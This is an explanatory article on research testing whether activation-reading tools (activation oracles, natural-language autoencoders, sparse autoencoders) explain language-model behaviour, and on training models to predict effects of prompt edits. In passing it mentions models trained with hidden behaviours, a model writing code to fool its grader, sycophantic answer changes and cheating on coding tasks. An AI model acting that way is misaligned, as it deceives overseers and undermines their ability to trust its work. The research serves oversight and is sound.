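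The agent's report also rejects the idea that Gemma had noticed the problem but kept quiet to seem helpful. The evidence for rejecting this idea is weaker, because asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

Some causes are hard to guess even when the model writes out its reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first in the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

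### Turning experiments into test questions

Each investigation supplies up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Edits with effects in between, such as the request for bugs, don't become claims. The gap is useful because 30 responses give only a rough estimate of each rate. For rates near 50%, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about 13 points, so a measured change of 35 points could easily come from a real change of 25.

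The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought each of those edits worth trying. Three filters then remove claims that would make poor questions:

- The cause must be concrete. This excludes cases such as a story whose main character changes name after any small change of wording.
- The effect must appear again when another agent makes the edit from a description of it.
- The edit must change only one thing.

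For Gemma, filtering and balancing the true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The main results were the same without the filters.

An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in Claude Opus fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The thorough version used for testing costs about $1.90, including $0.75 for five scores from the judge. An investigation is expensive compared with deleting one sentence and rerunning the model, but the tester doesn't have to know which sentence to delete.

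### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that turn activations into something a person or an agent can read.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed, the oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. At each placeholder, the software changes the oracle's own vector h to

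h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation from the other model. The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h. Training used about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the instructions the other model had received, or about the words just before or after the activation.

A natural-language autoencoder writes a description without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation h into text, and the other uses only that text to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training makes ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible. The quality of the reconstruction is

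1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

A description can help with reconstruction even if some of its details are false. In one test, the autoencoder's description of a rhyme about a rabbit included a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

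A sparse autoencoder expresses an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength. Most of the strengths are zero. The tester reads short labels for the strongest features. Unlike an attribution graph, the output doesn't include connections between features.

### No better than reading the conversation

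In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. It had either no tool or up to five calls to one of the three tools. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two models in place of Opus. The table shows the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
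|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's substantially. The tools didn't help on claims about Qwen3-8B either, with or without written reasoning. Allowing more calls or reading more tokens made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight. The scores without tools could be improved by an unknown amount, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them.

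The tools sometimes helped the agents and sometimes misled them. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent see that the names were misleading. In another conversation, Gemma had to look up goals on the streaming site Twitch and chose a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, the agent lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

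Tools mostly made the agent more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, the agent's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. Overall, its accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

The descriptions usually covered both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues had a model search the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for explicit statements that one caused the other. They found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). When the search covered the outputs for all tokens, not just those the agent chose to read, this rose to 1.2%.

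Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they contained some information, but almost all of it was already available from the conversation. Adding the clues to the agent's original predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

### Why the same kinds of tools had worked before

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had succeeded in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and an investigator tries to uncover it. In *Activation Oracles*, some models had learned to give clues to a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game in which the investigator had to find the motive behind a model's dozens of odd habits. Without access to the training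 data, the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural-language autoencoder and in under 3% without one. Sparse autoencoders didn't help in that game.

A secret word is fairly easy to recognise because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is already in the prompt, along with hundreds of other things. If a tool detects "max" and "min" in Gemma's activations, this only confirms that Gemma processed the names, which the tester already knew.

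Even in auditing games, other methods can work better than reading activations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that the most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the models being audited. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour, so a good result in one game may not carry over to another.

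Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas to test rather than proof of a cause. Karvonen and colleagues checked this on four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues by describing each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the activations, and asking for five possible causes. In every case, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, it seems that a tester could often get the same ideas by asking a capable model.

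### What the result means for mechanistic analysis

The agents could read activations but couldn't change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering (adding a vector to an activation to push the model towards some behaviour) because an agent that could intervene might run something close to the experiment instead of predicting its result. The rule is fair for this test, but it leaves out the internal methods that give the best evidence about causes.

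The three tools also describe activations one at a time or in short stretches, and none traces how one activation affects another. A full mechanistic analysis would trace those effects, so this result isn't evidence against that kind of analysis. It also isn't evidence that a circuit or an attribution graph would have done better. Researchers could run the same test on an attribution graph, because building one doesn't require changing the original model's activations, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't.

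They suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, or that they do contain it but current tools fail to extract it. The 0.6% figure fits either explanation. Training a natural-language autoencoder rewards descriptions that help rebuild one activation, which is a different task from stating what that activation causes.

Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Anthropic also uses these tools on more complicated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool the program that grades it. Karvonen and colleagues think that such behaviour may have clearer internal representations. This is possible, but researchers can't have much confidence in a tool's explanations of behaviour they can't check if it fails on behaviour they can.

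In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement, one of the paper's authors says the test is fair and the result counts against the tools, but expects them to be most useful where no suitable edit exists. For example, researchers may want to know whether a model avoided harming someone only because it recognised a test, but find it very hard to write a realistic version of the scenario. CHIVE can't show whether the tools are more useful in such cases, because editing the prompt can reveal every cause in its test set. For now, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

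### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims as training data. They added each claim to one of the model's own conversations as a follow-up question and trained the model to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36,824 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. The larger model had investigated its own behaviour, so it wasn't learning from a more capable investigator.

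The training data contained no questions about planted hints, so hints were a good test of whether the skill transferred. Each model saw a prompt containing a hint, along with its own answer, which agreed with the hint. It then had to judge whether removing the hint would change that answer. The table shows how often each model answered yes before and after training.

| Model | Hint | Yes when the hint mattered | Yes when it didn't |
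|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion on a moral dispute | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cue in a multiple-choice question | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion on a moral dispute | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Cue in a multiple-choice question | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes when asked whether the hint had affected the answer. After training, it was right in most cases involving users' opinions, but it still gave many false positives on multiple-choice questions. The large model almost never gave a false positive, but it missed most of the hints that had an effect. Its AUROC improved more than its yes-or-no answers suggest, so its probabilities are more useful than the answers themselves.

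On new CHIVE claims, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. Training them to write out the causes worked less well. The explanations they wrote helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong models because they contained confident predictions that were often wrong.

### Training on hints alone

An earlier method had done very well with hints and much less well otherwise. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write more faithful reasoning before they answer:

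1. Run the model on a question with a hint and on the same question without it.
2. Show a second model the reasoning from the first run, and have it predict the answer from the second.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence, until the prediction is right or ten attempts have failed.
4. Train the model towards reasoning that led to right predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

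They scored the result as

√(share of influential hints detected × share of other hints correctly dismissed)

so a model can't score well by blaming every hint. Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influential hints detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. After training, one model wrote that a wife's eating her husband's doughnut was probably unacceptable, but that it would answer "No" to match the user's opinion.

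Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". This raised the accuracy of the predictions by only about 2 points, and on two of the four main datasets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Skill didn't transfer between hints and these questions in either direction. Skill with hints in favour of an answer barely transferred even to hints against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. In that experiment, the score rose from 53% to 57% for hints against an answer and from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of one.

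Karvonen and colleagues cite the gap between 35 and 2 points as a sign that results with hints may overstate general performance. The failure to transfer supports this interpretation, but the two numbers come from different measures. The general questions also left less room for improvement, since about three-quarters of the predictions were typically right before training. And changing "most" to "least" creates a new question, so it doesn't show whether the model used a particular fact to answer the original.

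CHIVE's more varied training data may explain why its models did transfer to hints. The methods also differ in that Hase and Potts changed the reasoning before the answer, while Karvonen and colleagues trained a reply to a question asked afterwards. Neither group tested the other's method on its own questions.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider?

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have learned only general facts about how it responds, which an outside observer could also learn. To test whether models use more than such facts, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training therefore seems to have taught the models which kinds of edit matter to a given model, without giving them special access to their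 own internal processes.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in November. The study added a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about the assistant, partly on data from CHIVE's procedure. On tests for behaviours such as changing an answer to please the user and cheating on coding tasks, the observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907. A more capable outside model that read the same conversations scored 0.828. Activation oracles scored 0.796, so reading activations again did no better than reading the conversation.

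Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the study takes as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights. But both scored much lower than the outside model that had no such training, so they may simply have learned badly from the data. Karvonen and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because it runs in both directions between models of similar size. However, it covers only one pair of small models, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an advantage might appear with more training data.
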